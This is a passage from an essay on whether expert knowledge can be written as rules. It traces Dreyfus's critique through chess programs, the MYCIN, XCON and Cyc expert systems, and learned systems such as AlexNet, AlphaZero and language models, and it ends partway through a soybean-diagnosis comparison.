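The evidence for the five stages is weak. They come mostly from reflection on what learning feels like, and a player for whom the move "just pops" up can't tell by introspection what produced it. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), the brothers reported a test in which the international master Julio Kaplan played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan didn't need much conscious reasoning to play well, but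 the test involved only one player, didn't address the three middle stages, and can't rule out fast unconscious rules. The order of the stages isn't universal either, since children learn to speak without starting from rules of grammar. Dreyfus himself quotes Wittgenstein's remark that nobody teaches us language by strict rules.

Simon explained grandmasters' quick play differently. In experments he ran with William Chase in the early 1970s, players saw a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. Masters replaced far more pieces than beginners when the position came from a real game, but did hardly better when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon inferred that masters have stored tens of thousands of familiar patterns, each linked to moves worth considering. On this view, a grandmaster thinks of a move quickly because he recognises a pattern.

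This explains the results with random positions, which the five-stage model does not. It also fits Kaplan's performance. Simon's account still relies on rules, though unusual ones, of the form "if this pattern is on the board, consider that move". Nobody could recite tens of thousands of them, so experts might follow rules they can't state.

Dreyfus's suggestion was similar to Simon's. He recalls that he and his brother Stuart proposed that the brain stores whole situations, like holograms, together with responses that once worked. He later called this idea "somewhat vague and implausible". The two sides disagreed about how a player matches a new position to an old one. Simon thought players pick out and compare features, such as which piece stands next to which. The Dreyfus brothers thought two positions can look similar as a whole without sharing a list of features.

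### MacHack and Deep Blue

Dreyfus's most quoted mistake was also about chess. In his 1965 report he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and told how a ten-year-old had beaten one. Two years later Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the time and had made no prediction. This is true of the quoted sentence, but the report also classed chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

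Dreyfus had a real obstacle in mind, the rapid growth in the number of move sequences as a program looks further ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 30 in chess and 7 in draughts. A program that looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must therefore examine 30⁶ or 729 million sequences in chess, against about 118,000 in draughts. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this search by "zeroing in" on the promising part of the board, and that no program could do the same. Greenblatt's program used rules to pick out plausible moves and looked further only at those.

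IBM's Deep Blue relied much more on search. When it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was examining around 200 million positions a second, and its programmers had worked with grandmasters on the formula for scoring them. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a program would be champion within ten years, but it took forty. This victory by a digital computer refutes the claim that only human-like "zeroing in" can produce master play. It leaves open how human masters play, since nobody thinks that Kasparov examined 200 million positions a second.

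A chess position contains everything that matters for choosing a good move, and nobody has to work out whether the temperature of the pieces is relevant. Under the pattern Dreyfus described in 1974, programs should succeed at tasks like chess, so success at chess does not answer the regress of situations.

### Rules about the world and rules of arithmetic

This dispute conflates the claim that human experts don't follow rules with the claim that no formal system can reproduce what they do. Deep Blue shows that a formal system can do this for a task even when the experts themselves don't follow rules.

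A trained neural network is also a formal system, because it runs on fixed rules of arithmetic. If such a network does what an expert does, the claim that no formal system can do so is false for that task. Dreyfus sometimes came close to making that claim in general. Papert quotes him as arguing in 1967 that a digital computer cannot exhibit intelligent behaviour. Bar-Hillel wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out which kind of pen John's box was in. Today's language models usually interpret such sentences correctly, and they can change their reading if James Bond appears in the story.

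They do this without anyone having written rules about boxes, playpens or spies. The numbers that represent "pen" inside the network change with the surrounding words, and the numbers for those words change too, much as the unknowns in Papert's equations depend on each other. Nobody specifies which facts are relevant. Training has adjusted the network's weights so that some words affect the result more than others, and the calculation ends after the last layer. Dreyfus was therefore right that something other than a rule about situations could stop the regress, though if he thought that no digital computer could contain it, he was wrong.

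Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical device. He rejected the belief that a program can produce intelligence by applying rules to symbols that stand for facts about the world. In 1992 he welcomed neural networks as the missing answer to the question "what else could it be", because their designers supply examples instead of rules. But he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do, and he thought that intelligence also requires a body.

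A defender of Newell and Simon can answer that training may have produced rules inside the network that no one has yet found. At Manchester, Turing made much the same point about the brain. The success of networks doesn't exclude that possibility, but it has removed the argument that the rules must exist because nothing else could produce the behaviour.

Papert did not foresee this outcome either. He complained that Dreyfus recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous", and argued that a computer a million times larger might succeed where small ones had failed. Size has mattered a great deal. But Papert also dismissed people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organise themselves, whom he saw as extremists of the opposite kind. He expected intelligence to come from knowledge, and thought the main obstacles would be money and a shortage of talented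 people.

Dreyfus's case still supports a narrower claim, that nobody can write down enough rules about an open-ended field to do what its experts do. His arguments make this plausible but don't prove it. They also don't show how far written rules can go in a more limited field, such as diagnosing blood infections, where the builders of expert systems first tried them.

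## How expert systems collected rules and where they broke

MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. It eventually had about 500 rules. Choosing an antibiotic takes judgement because doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, but it is a much more limited task than understanding a children's story.

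### From interview to rule

Edward Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineering" for the work of getting a specialist's knowledge into a program, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. *Knowledge Engineering*, by the same Stanford group, describes the procedure. The knowledge engineer, who understands the program but knows much less about the subject, interviews the specialist until they agree on what the rules will be about, such as organisms, cultures and sites of infection. The group considered this the most difficult part, partly because the words a specialist uses with a novice are probably not good enough for expert work. The two then go round a loop:

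1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes them in the program.
3. The engineer reruns some old cases to check that the program still handles them.
4. If it doesn't, the engineer discusses the problem with the specialist and they return to step 1.
5. The specialist tries the program on new cases until something goes wrong.
6. They return to step 1, or stop once a substantial number of cases have caused no trouble.

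In an example from 1974, a user types in a new rule: if a blood culture grows a rod-shaped organism that is gram-negative (it doesn't keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain) and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), and the organism is thought to have entered the body through the gut, then it is probably a *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. The program asks the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10. The user types 9, which the program stores as 0.9.

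MYCIN then prints its own version of the rule for approval, leaving out the words "you think". The condition is now that the organism entered through the gut. A doctor using the program still has to judge whether it did, and the rule doesn't help with that. MYCIN also asks whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate". The rule's author could add an explanation for puzzled users, but the team admitted that this couldn't guarantee that the author and users meant the same thing by the word.

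The team had assumed that a specialist could write each new rule without looking at the others or learning how the program would use it. This was only partly true, because some specialists couldn't say how strong a piece of evidence was until they saw the numbers in similar rules.

### What the numbers meant

The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly evidence counts against or for a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y*, MYCIN combines them as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), which gives the same result in either order. With 0.7 and 0.4, this gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 below certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap.

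This formula lets weak evidence add up too quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each give 0.89. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a different problem, caused by contrary evidence. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine good rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. Since MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, one rule could cancel all the others. In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals. In this example, dividing 0.199 by 0.2 keeps the result above 0.99.

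The specialists who supplied the rules also supplied the numbers. Victor Yu, for example, wrote the rules for meningitis. A few of the numbers rested on published statistics, such as how often each organism causes meningitis at a given age, but most combined several considerations. The rule about burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which isn't the only organism that infects burns, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability by 20 per cent or that the expert was only 20 per cent sure there was any connection, and nobody could tell from the number which was meant.

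In 1976 the team argued by e-mail about Yu's numbers, some of which were as small as 0.05. Bill Clancey, then a student on the project, doubted that anyone could weigh a fact independently of its context. In his example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, clouds supported rain with a factor of 0.1 and summer counted against it with −0.9, which came to −0.8 under the formula of the time. But Clancey didn't expect clouds in summer, so he took them much more seriously then than in winter. He could write a separate rule for cloudy summer days, but he would then need one for every other combination that changes what the evidence means. Although Clancey was building an expert system himself, his objection is close to Dreyfus's point that what a fact counts for depends on the situation.

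Jan Aikins, another member of the team, worried that precise numbers would invite specialists elsewhere to disagree. Yu answered that if a doctor on the East Coast had data against a number, "we had better know about it". An advantage of codification is that it lets others check a weight, which they can't do when it exists only in a specialist's head.

The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors, which expressed how strongly evidence supported a conclusion, hardly mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. Rounding to steps of 0.2 changed none of the treatments. Allowing only 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list of suspected organisms in nine cases but the treatment in only three, probably because one drug often works against many organisms. MYCIN could therefore work without an exact account of how the specialists weighed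 evidence, which they could not give.

### MYCIN and the Stanford physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. Five members of Stanford's infectious diseases faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases and prescribed treatment. They could consult textbooks and had no time limit. MYCIN worked from the same summaries, and the researchers included the treatment each patient had actually received among the prescriptions to be rated. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated them all, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

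The specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best of the five faculty members, 55.5 per cent for the five on average and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, and the test covered only ten cases. But MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism. The patients' own doctors also achieved this, but often by giving two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

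This is good evidence that written rules can match specialists at a task that takes years of training. Yu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the program's thoroughness, since it never leaves out a rare disease once someone has entered it. The study didn't test the perceptual skill that Polanyi's medical students struggled to acquire, because someone else had already examined the patients. In one case an important clue was purpura, a rash of purple spots, which a doctor had already recognised and written down. The comparison was still fair, because the Stanford doctors also had only the summaries.

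Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, few hospital wards had a suitable terminal, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept the program and what it would cost. These obstacles came from hospitals and the computers of the time, so they are not evidence about tacit knowledge.

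MYCIN's brittleness is more relevant. A program is brittle if it works well on the cases its authors had in mind but fails badly just outside them. In one case, Stanford physicians started treating a sick child but MYCIN did not recommend treatment, because it had no rules about infections at other sites in the body. The team could have written such rules. However, *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that programs like MYCIN often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops. A good doctor notices that a case is unusual and calls a colleague. Writing a rule for that would require describing in advance cases that nobody has foreseen, so brittleness does support Dreyfus.

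### XCON

The most successful expert system in industry configured computers. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX-11/780, so almost every order was different. Someone had to check that each order was complete, add whatever was missing and work out where everything went. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this and failed. He wrote a rule-based one called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

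He started from two manuals and a Digital engineer's account of how the task divides into smaller ones. After three months he had about 250 rules, which were enough for simple orders, and he guessed that this was half of what the program needed. He then showed its results to Digital's experts. Whenever they found a mistake, they described the situation and said what the program should have done. This usually reminded them of related matters, so one mistake led to several new rules. Five months later there were about 750 rules, and the special cases had taken twice as many as the basic task.

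The experts evidently already knew these things and could state them, but only when a wrong answer brought them to mind. This is tacit knowledge in the weakest sense, and the engineer's loop collects it quite well.

In late 1979 six experts checked R1/XCon's work on Digital's 50 latest orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the rest, and found 12 mistakes. All but two were in details finer than Digital's staff normally worked out. McDermott corrected the rules after each batch of ten, so this was partly a test and partly more development. Digital started using the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of university lecture notes.

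XCON's success made it expensive to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that after seven years the program had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for its successor.

This cost is poor evidence for Polanyi or Dreyfus. The rules changed largely because Digital's products did, and its engineers could describe the new components because they had designed them. Interference between rules was also part of the difficulty. When two rules fit the same situation, the program usually applies the more specific one, so adding a rule can stop an old, unchanged one from working. Large tax codes are hard to maintain for a similar reason.

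Hardware also contributed to the decline of expert systems. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs. The market for these machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper workstations could do the same work. This hurt the companies that sold expert systems, but it didn't affect the quality of the rules.

### What the interviews left out

Feigenbaum was already calling knowledge acquisition a bottleneck in the 1970s. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call the problem "well-known and crucial". They worked with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN with its medical rules removed so that others could add their own. Having the software ready made it more obvious that someone still had to find out what the expert knew. The Stanford group also wrote TEIRESIAS, a program to help specialists correct rules themselves, but the group's medical collaborators never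 used the whole program routinely.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe thought that knowledge engineers' methods were part of the problem. From 1986 she spent several years observing them in their laboratories, and she published her findings in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The engineers talked about knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head, and they complained that experts were bad at explaining it. They often relied on interviews with a single specialist and seldom watched that person at work. An anthropologist would watch, expecting people's accounts of their work to differ from what they do. Forsythe argued that the interviews missed what the specialist took for granted and whatever depended on colleagues and workplace routines.

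The engineers' accounts of their own work had similar gaps. When Forsythe asked what they did, they talked about writing programs and solving problems, but she saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering e-mail and keeping the laboratory running.

Forsythe's fieldwork supports the claim that experts can't readily state what they know. She could describe some of what the interviews had missed, so her work doesn't show that nobody could state it. A better observer might have captured more of this knowledge, but Forsythe didn't compare programs built from interviews with programs built from observation. An experiment on diagnosing soybean diseases came closer to this test by comparing an expert's stated rules with rules that a program derived from cases. Forsythe's doubts also apply to the experts whom AI companies now pay to write rubrics.

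### Cyc

Douglas Lenat blamed brittleness on a lack of common sense. If you tell a program for diagnosing skin diseases about a rusty old car, he said, it may conclude that the car has measles. No dermatologist would think of mentioning that cars don't catch measles, so interviewing more dermatologists wouldn't help. To solve this commonsense knowledge problem, Lenat started Cyc at a research consortium in Texas. The project moved to its own company, Cycorp, in the 1990s. Cyc's staff entered statements in a formal language, for example that people who die stay dead. Lenat hoped that once Cyc had enough of them, it could learn the rest by reading.

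By the early 2020s, after some 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained roughly 25 to 30 million assertions. That exceeded even the ten million elements of knowledge that Minsky proposed for readers who doubted his lower estimate, though his elements may not correspond to Cyc's assertions. Cyc still could not educate itself by reading.

Cyc's staff did find partial answers to Dreyfus. Since a statement can be true in one setting and false in another, they divided the assertions into contexts called microtheories. Vampires can then exist in the microtheory for *Dracula* but not in the one for biology. A person or program must still choose the right microtheory, and Dreyfus said that this step would lead to a regress. To speed up searches, the staff also added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, which help with the kinds of question that the staff expected.

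Lenat defended the project until his death in August 2023. That summer he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* and argued that language models produce plausible answers but reason unreliably, whereas Cyc can print each step that led to a conclusion. They suggested combining the two so that Cyc could check a model's claims. Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, but a chain of written assertions is still easier to audit than a network's weights. Cycorp carried on after Lenat's death as a small private company that sells applications of Cyc to businesses.

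Cyc is the best evidence for Dreyfus's narrower claim that nobody can write down enough rules about an open-ended field. It isn't conclusive, because Cycorp kept most of Cyc private and published few tests that outsiders could repeat. Lenat could also say the work was unfinished, or a critic could blame his choice of formal logic. But lack of money or time is a weaker excuse for Cyc than for most expert systems, since its staff worked on it for nearly forty years.

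## How learning from examples replaced written rules

While Cyc's staff were still entering statements by hand, other researchers got computers to recognise photographs, play Go and write prose without stating rules for any of these tasks. The computers learned from examples: pictures that people had labelled, recorded and simulated games, and ordinary text. All three kinds of learning depend on the same small calculation, repeated an enormous number of times during training.

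### One training step

Suppose a program has to tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart in photographs. A rule author might start with the field-guide rule that a jaguar's rosettes usually have small spots inside them and a leopard's usually don't. But the program receives only numbers for the colour of each pixel, so the author would have to define a rosette using those numbers. The definition would have to work whether the animal was in sun or shade, and whether it was photographed from the side or from behind.

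A training step avoids this work:

1. The program takes a photograph that someone has labelled "leopard" and feeds its pixel values into the network.
2. The network's last layer produces a score for each category, say 1 for leopard, 2 for jaguar and 0 for cheetah. The program raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.
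3. The program calculates the loss. As with the tutor's next word, this is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the one right answer. It is the simplest case of a measure called cross-entropy, and here it comes to −ln 0.245, or about 1.41.
4. The program works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. For the score of the right category this is its probability minus 1, or −0.755. For the other two it is simply their probabilities. A weight's gradient is one of these figures times the number that the weight multiplies. If that number is 2, the weight leading to "leopard" has a gradient of −1.51.
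5. The program moves each weight a little way against its gradient. If it moves them by a tenth of the gradient, the leopard weight rises by 0.151, and the matching weights for jaguar and cheetah fall by 0.133 and 0.018.

Changing just these three weights raises the probability of "leopard" for this photograph to 0.357 and lowers the loss to 1.03. In practice the program changes the weights in every layer, and it finds their gradients by working backwards from the output, a method called backpropagation.

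The field guide's rule would have gone between the first two steps, where pixels turn into scores. The programmer writes only the general form of that calculation, and training sets the numbers in it. The programmer also writes rules for computing the loss and adjusting the weights, but these would be the same if the system were learning to recognise fire engines. The person who labelled the photograph has to recognise a leopard but doesn't have to explain how.

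### Photographs with labels

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, now known as AlexNet, that won the image-recognition contest of 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built it with 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through the full set about 90 times with 128 photographs per step, or roughly 850,000 steps. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

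Each entry in the contest could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto team's guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The team averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network with an error rate of 18.2 per cent would still have won easily.

The runner-up also learned from labelled photographs, but its designers had chosen by hand which features of an image to measure, while AlexNet learned its features too. The contest therefore did not compare learning with a purely rule-based program. AlexNet's first layer came to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour, although nobody had programmed it to. In a prologue they added later, the Toronto researchers recall that most of their colleagues had thought a vision system needed careful hand design. They conclude that with enough data and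 computation "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues. Polanyi similarly thought that people identify a face by relying on many clues at once.

People still had to decide which categories a network would learn to recognise. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection whose categories are nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains how the organisers chose 1,000 of these categories so that none included another. In 2011 they removed "New Zealand beach" because they had added a task that involved drawing a box round the object. The next year they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which is the main reason a network trained on the result can tell 120 breeds apart.

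The labelling was simple. Search engines supplied candidate photographs for each category, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website read the category's definition and confirmed or rejected each photograph. Several workers voted on each one. Russakovsky and colleagues note that it might take five people to identify a Burmese cat reliably, but fewer to identify a cat. When they checked 1,500 of the contest's test photographs, they found only five wrong labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, counts this labelling as an example of what the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call "ghost work".

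That impressive rate measures only whether the named object is in the picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers saw no alternative labels, so they couldn't say that another category fitted better. Each photograph also has only one official label, even if it shows several things. The Toronto team found pictures where it was unclear whether the label should refer to a cherry or to something else in view. In these cases, the label leaves out most of what anyone looking at the photograph would notice.

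The labels weren't enough to train AlexNet either. Each label picks one of 1,000 categories, which conveys about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits for 60 million weights. The team therefore built in some knowledge of its own. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. The team also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, since a photograph of a leopard still shows a leopard when mirrored. Without these copies, the network did much worse on new photographs than on the ones it had trained on.

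### From expert games to self-play

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about machine learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Strong players often explain a move by saying that it has good shape, a judgment that is hard to turn into a program.

DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo began with human examples. DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves that strong players had chosen in about 30 million positions from online games. The players did not have to explain their moves. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

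AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. Its network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each move, along with a value *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. At first the weights are random and the play is too. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, concentrating on moves that have a high probability or a good value, or that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The loss for each position is then

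*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, this term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second is cross-entropy again, summed over all the moves, with the search's probabilities in place of a human expert's choice. The third is a small penalty for large weights, where θ stands for all the network's weights.

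AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, training on thousands of specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading program, which scored positions using features that people had designed. After nine hours and 44 million games of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and an artificial time limit of a minute per move. DeepMind repeated the match under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Stockfish's developers have since replaced their hand-written scoring formula with a neural network.

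AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, whereas Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero could work with fewer because its network's probabilities directed the search to promising moves. Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". This approach is a good answer to Dreyfus's claim that no program could zero in on the important part of the board, though AlphaZero still examined far more positions than a human grandmaster does.

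Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge they supplied. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games. The network's input and output were grids that matched the board. The team used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much to randomise play during training, and it declared very long games of chess and shogi drawn. It supplied no knowledge about good shape in Go, king safety or the value of a queen.

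This was enough because the rules of chess define exactly who has won. A good move is one that helps to win, so the final score captures almost everything a chess player cares about. Tutoring has no such rules. A program could hold millions of conversations with a simulated pupil, but someone would first have to define a successful conversation and build a pupil who makes mistakes as children do.

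### Text written for other purposes

Pretraining a language model requires no labellers or written rules, because the next word of any text can serve as the right answer. People wrote the text for other purposes, such as reporting a case, arguing with a neighbour or explaining fractions.

The score, or loss, is the cross-entropy of the next token. It is as simple as AlexNet's, but lowering it can take a lot of knowledge. Suppose a medical report describes a child with a fever, a stiff neck and purple spots, then names the bacterium the laboratory found. A model that gives the correct name a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of about 0.5. Memorising this report wouldn't help a model with the next one. To do well on reports it has never seen, the model has to capture in its weights something of how symptoms and organisms go together. MYCIN's builders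 had to get such connections from specialists one rule at a time.

A model can also reduce the same loss by learning common-sense regularities that affect which words people write. In the version of Lenat's story where Mary smashes "it", for example, a model will predict the next sentence better if it assigns more probability to mentions of broken glass. Nobody has to list these regularities beforehand, or even notice them.

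Pretraining therefore matters more than the other two cases for the question of tacit knowledge. Experts who can't explain their judgement still write down its results. A teacher may not know how she chooses her replies, but thousands of them contain evidence of how she does it. The model can't learn from text what an expert notices if it never affects what anyone writes. In the medical report, someone had already seen the spots and named them. The score also depends on predicting what people are likely to write, whether or not it is true or wise, so the model scores well by predicting common mistakes where people tend to make them.

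GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, was an early sign of how much a model could learn this way. OpenAI tested it by putting a few solved problems in its input, without further training. It got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones, but only about 21 per cent of problems like 6 + (4 × 8). It would probably have struggled with the pupil's 6 times 9 + 2.

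OpenAI's staff had chosen the text, using a program to filter web pages and favour those that resembled collections they already considered good. They trained the model on all of Wikipedia more than three times, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. They also chose the network's design and how it splits text into tokens. These choices put some human judgement into the model, but none of them was a rule of medicine or arithmetic.

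### Proofs and professional work

The abilities of newer models come from later stages of training as well as from pretraining. Some of these abilities bear on what Polanyi and Dreyfus thought could not be written down. Polanyi, for example, had found no rules for hitting on a good idea. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and scored high enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's answers.

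Experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct, which is unusual. They agree less about the kinds of work in GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025. Experienced people in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional in just under half of the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2, and models have improved further since.

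This is strong evidence that a system can do much expert work without anyone writing down the expert's rules, but weaker evidence that it can do a whole job. The tasks in GDPval came with full instructions and the necessary files, while a lawyer often has to find out first what the client needs. The graders also saw only the finished work, so the test didn't measure whether a client would have trusted the adviser.

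### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a method that relies on more computation eventually overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only general methods, mainly search and learning, that can discover those contents.

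Sutton attacked the same practice as Dreyfus, but his argument depends only on the claim that computation gets cheaper faster than people can write rules, not on a view of how people understand things.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks are a poor example of doing without human knowledge, because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. He also mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he argued, because they know that stop signs are red. More training pictures might cure it, but people would have to collect and label them. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because it only moves the human work somewhere else.

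Sutton's examples support his argument less clearly than he suggests. Deep Blue's scoring formula drew a good deal on grandmasters' knowledge, and Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Later vision research supports his argument better. In 2020, researchers at Google trained vision transformers, networks with much less built-in knowledge of images. These did slightly worse than convolutional networks when both were trained only on the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet contest, but better after training on around 300 million. Data can therefore replace at least some built-in knowledge, although those 300 million pictures also had labels.

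Brooks is right that much of the work moved, but he goes too far when he says that labelling pictures is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a stage that corrects for colour. To program that stage, someone has to work out how colours change with the light. Someone labelling a stop sign only has to recognise one, and can do that without knowing how they do it. This difference is crucial for tacit knowledge, because the labeller supplies a judgement without explaining it. His objection is also much weaker against AlphaZero, whose makers supplied little beyond the rules of the game.

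Brooks expected cost to be another obstacle, because chips were improving more slowly than before. Sutton's argument has held so far because companies have responded by spending more, but it is unclear how long they can keep doing so.

### Dreyfus's objections after deep learning

In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus sided with Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons in the 1950s. Rosenblatt had argued that it is easier to build a system that learns and then study it than to specify intelligent behaviour in advance. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book about what perceptrons can't do, and funding for this research dried up. Their proofs applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, but many readers thought they covered deeper networks too.

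The brothers thought that if networks with many layers succeeded, researchers would have to give up the belief that intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world. They have turned out to be largely right. Their objection to writing down common sense as facts and rules still stands, but it doesn't apply to learned systems, which don't do this.

The brothers were too pessimistic about the networks themselves. They warned that the commonsense knowledge problem "may be looming on the neural net horizon". Language models still make odd mistakes, but the problem has not stopped their progress as it stopped Cyc's. The brothers also noted that networks were bad at solving problems step by step and were unimpressed by researchers who promised to fix this in time, but the Olympiad proofs show that the researchers were right.

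Other objections remain open because the new systems bypassed them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that a network would need a humanlike body, with needs and emotions, to learn from its own experience what people find appropriate. Language models have no such body, but they learn from text written by people who do. Their success shows that a system can acquire a good deal of common sense second-hand, but not whether anything without a body could have acquired it from its own experience.

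The brothers also thought intelligence needs purposes of its own, but in all three cases people supplied the purpose. ImageNet's organisers decided that dog breeds were worth telling apart, the rules of chess define winning, and OpenAI's staff decided which web pages were good enough to imitate.

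## Experts' stated rules compared with models of their decisions

Expert systems used specialists' descriptions of their work, while trained networks learn from records of what people did. Those records don't necessarily contain more knowledge than the descriptions. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask experts for their rules, build a model from the same experts' decisions, and try both on new cases. A group in Illinois ran a similar test in 1980 using diseased soybeans.

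### Soybean diseases

The two sets of rules appear in Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky's *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*. Michalski, Davis and colleagues later explained in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* that both sets used a list of 41 features of a sick plant and its surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any spots. The group chose features that a farmer could report without a microscope.

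Plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the group turned their descriptions into rules. The rule for downy mildew gives 80 per cent of the score to significant signs, such as mildew on the underside of the leaves, and 20 per cent to confirmatory signs, such as early loss of leaves. A plant with six of the seven significant signs and one of the two confirmatory ones scores 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 0.79. The program lists the disease with the highest score first, followed by any other disease that scores within 0.2 of it.

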